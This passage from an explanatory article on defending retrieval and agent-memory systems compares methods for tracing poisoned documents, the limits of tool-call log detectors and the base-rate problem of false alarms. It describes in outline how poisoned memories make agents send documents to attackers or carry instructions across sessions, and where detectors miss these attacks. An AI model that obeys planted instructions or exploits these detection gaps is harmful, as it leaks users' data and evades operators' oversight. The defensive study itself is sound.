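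In the same study, models gave poisoned answers with more confidence than clean ones, and more consistently when asked repeatedly. An operator who reviewed only low-confidence answers would therefore tend to miss the poisoned ones.

### Tracing a bad answer to its source

Once someone reports a bad answer, the operator can trace it back to the text that caused it. RAGForensics does this for documents by searching the index again with the same question and having a language model judge which results could have produced the answer. It sets those aside and repeats the process with the documents ranked next.

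*Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), which proposes a competing method, compares several ways of finding the responsible documents. The table gives some of its accuracy results with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Method | Two versions of *PoisonedRAG* and three other attacks | Jamming, BadRAG, Phantom and AgentPoison |
|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | 96%–98% | 28%–38% |
| RobustRAG | 69%–87% | 97%–100% |
| Looking for text that a language model finds surprising | 51%–62% | 50%–54% |

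RAGForensics did worst on BadRAG, Phantom and AgentPoison, the attacks most relevant to backdoors because they all depend on a trigger. It wrongly flagged at most 2% of clean documents in the Jamming, BadRAG and Phantom tests, so most of its errors there must have been poisoned documents it missed. A judge that checks for text supporting a false answer may miss a document that makes the model refuse or express an opinion. RobustRAG had the opposite pattern, but wrongly flagged up to 38% of clean documents in the first group of attacks. For a single incident, an investigator could feasibly run both methods and read every document that either one flags.

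For an agent, the investigator can remove one retrieved memory at a time and replay the task to see whether the behaviour changes. *DriftGuard* (2026) notes that this requires a separate replay for every memory. If a task takes two minutes and used ten memories, the replays take 20 minutes. They also have to run in a simulated environment, because replaying a flight booking with real tools could buy the ticket again. *DriftGuard* aims to measure each memory's contribution while the system is serving users.

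Removing one memory at a time works for records that are harmful only in combination, but it fails when two records make the same false claim. Removing either leaves the other in place, so neither appears to matter. The investigator can avoid this by also removing groups of similar records.

All these methods start after someone has noticed the problem, possibly weeks after the attack. By then the assistant may have rewritten its memory, and someone may have edited the index, so a name in the log may refer to different text. The log should therefore keep a copy or fingerprint of each document and memory as the model received it.

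### What tool-call logs can show

Agents usually log each tool use, so checking the logs seems a simple way to detect poisoned memories. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, studied attacks that store a rule in an agent's memory telling it to send documents to the attacker. If the attacker's address is stored only in memory, the agent has to look it up before sending anything, so the log should show a memory lookup followed by a message.

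This sequence appeared in all 289 successful attacks that Leong counted, across four models and both email and document sharing. Leong acknowledges that this result is nearly true by definition, because the agent had no other way to get the address. Many trials also repeated the same scenario, so no single experiment was large enough to rule out an exception rate of 10%.

The June 2026 version of the paper recommended using the sequence as a first filter for attacks. Leong has since withdrawn that recommendation because harmless tasks produce the same sequence, such as looking up a colleague's address and emailing her. Across 13 models, the detector wrongly flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of its alarms would be real.

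Checking the recipient did not solve the problem, because a rule that flagged messages to outside addresses also caught all 129 legitimate business emails to outsiders in the test. A rule that required both an outside address and the suspicious sequence still flagged 45% of them.

An earlier classifier had looked much better, with an AUC of 0.99, but it only had to separate successful attacks from failed ones, and the test included no ordinary sessions. The data contained just 22 different patterns of tool use, and a lookup table of those patterns did equally well. When Leong tested the classifier on patterns missing from its training data, it did no better than always choosing the more common outcome.

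The detector also fails completely when the software retrieves memories itself and puts them in the prompt, because the log then contains no lookup by the agent. In one comparison using GPT-4.1, the sequence appeared in all 39 successful attacks when the agent used a memory tool, and in none of 57 when the software supplied the memory. Operators can fix this by logging the software's retrievals. OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for software logs, already defines separate entries for them. Logging these retrievals would help an investigator trace an attack, but harmless tasks would still look the same as malicious ones.

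### Following an agent across sessions

Researchers at the universities of Regina and Calgary studied 2,614 simulated attack runs covering four kinds of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. One of the researchers says in an article republished by Stuff that checks of individual steps could miss two of these, backdoor triggering and slow drift.

In some runs, the agent's behaviour looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next, before the attack succeeded. An operator who closed an investigation because the agent seemed to have returned to normal could therefore miss the attack. The researchers recommend judging the whole sequence of interactions.

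*ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, notes that the researchers constructed the attacks themselves, so the study does not estimate how common such attacks are. It also describes a test by Unit 42, the security research group of Palo Alto Networks, on an Amazon Bedrock agent. Malicious text altered the agent's summary of one session, and the software carried the attacker's instructions into later sessions. An auditor with logs of only the later sessions would find the instructions but not where they came from.

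### Rare attacks and false alarms

A detector can be very accurate in a laboratory and still produce mostly false alarms in service. Benchmarks often contain equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples, whereas real attacks may be extremely rare. If $\pi$ is the share of retrievals that are poisoned, $s$ the share of those that the detector catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

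$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose 10 of a million retrievals are poisoned, and the detector catches 99% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It raises about 10 true alerts and 10,000 false ones, so about one alert in 1,000 is real. At five minutes per alert, a person would need more than 830 hours to review them all.

Some existing filters have far higher false-positive rates. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) tested the TrustRAG filter on collections with no planted documents and measured rates of 20.5% on Natural Questions and 47.2% on MS MARCO, another set of search questions.

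The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 for half of the alerts in the example to be real. Confirming a rate that low would take around 300,000 clean examples with no false alarms.

The detector in the example is still useful for deciding where to run a slower check. It flags about 10,000 of a million retrievals, including nearly all the poisoned ones. The system could then answer each flagged question again without the suspicious document and compare the two answers. If this second check also caught 99% of attacks with 1% false alarms, and its mistakes were unrelated to the detector's, about 10 true alerts and 100 false ones would remain. In practice, an unusual but harmless document might trigger both the detector and the second check, which would leave more false alerts.

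Grouping the alerts by document could reduce the work further. If one planted document caused all ten poisoned retrievals, a reviewer would need to read it only once.
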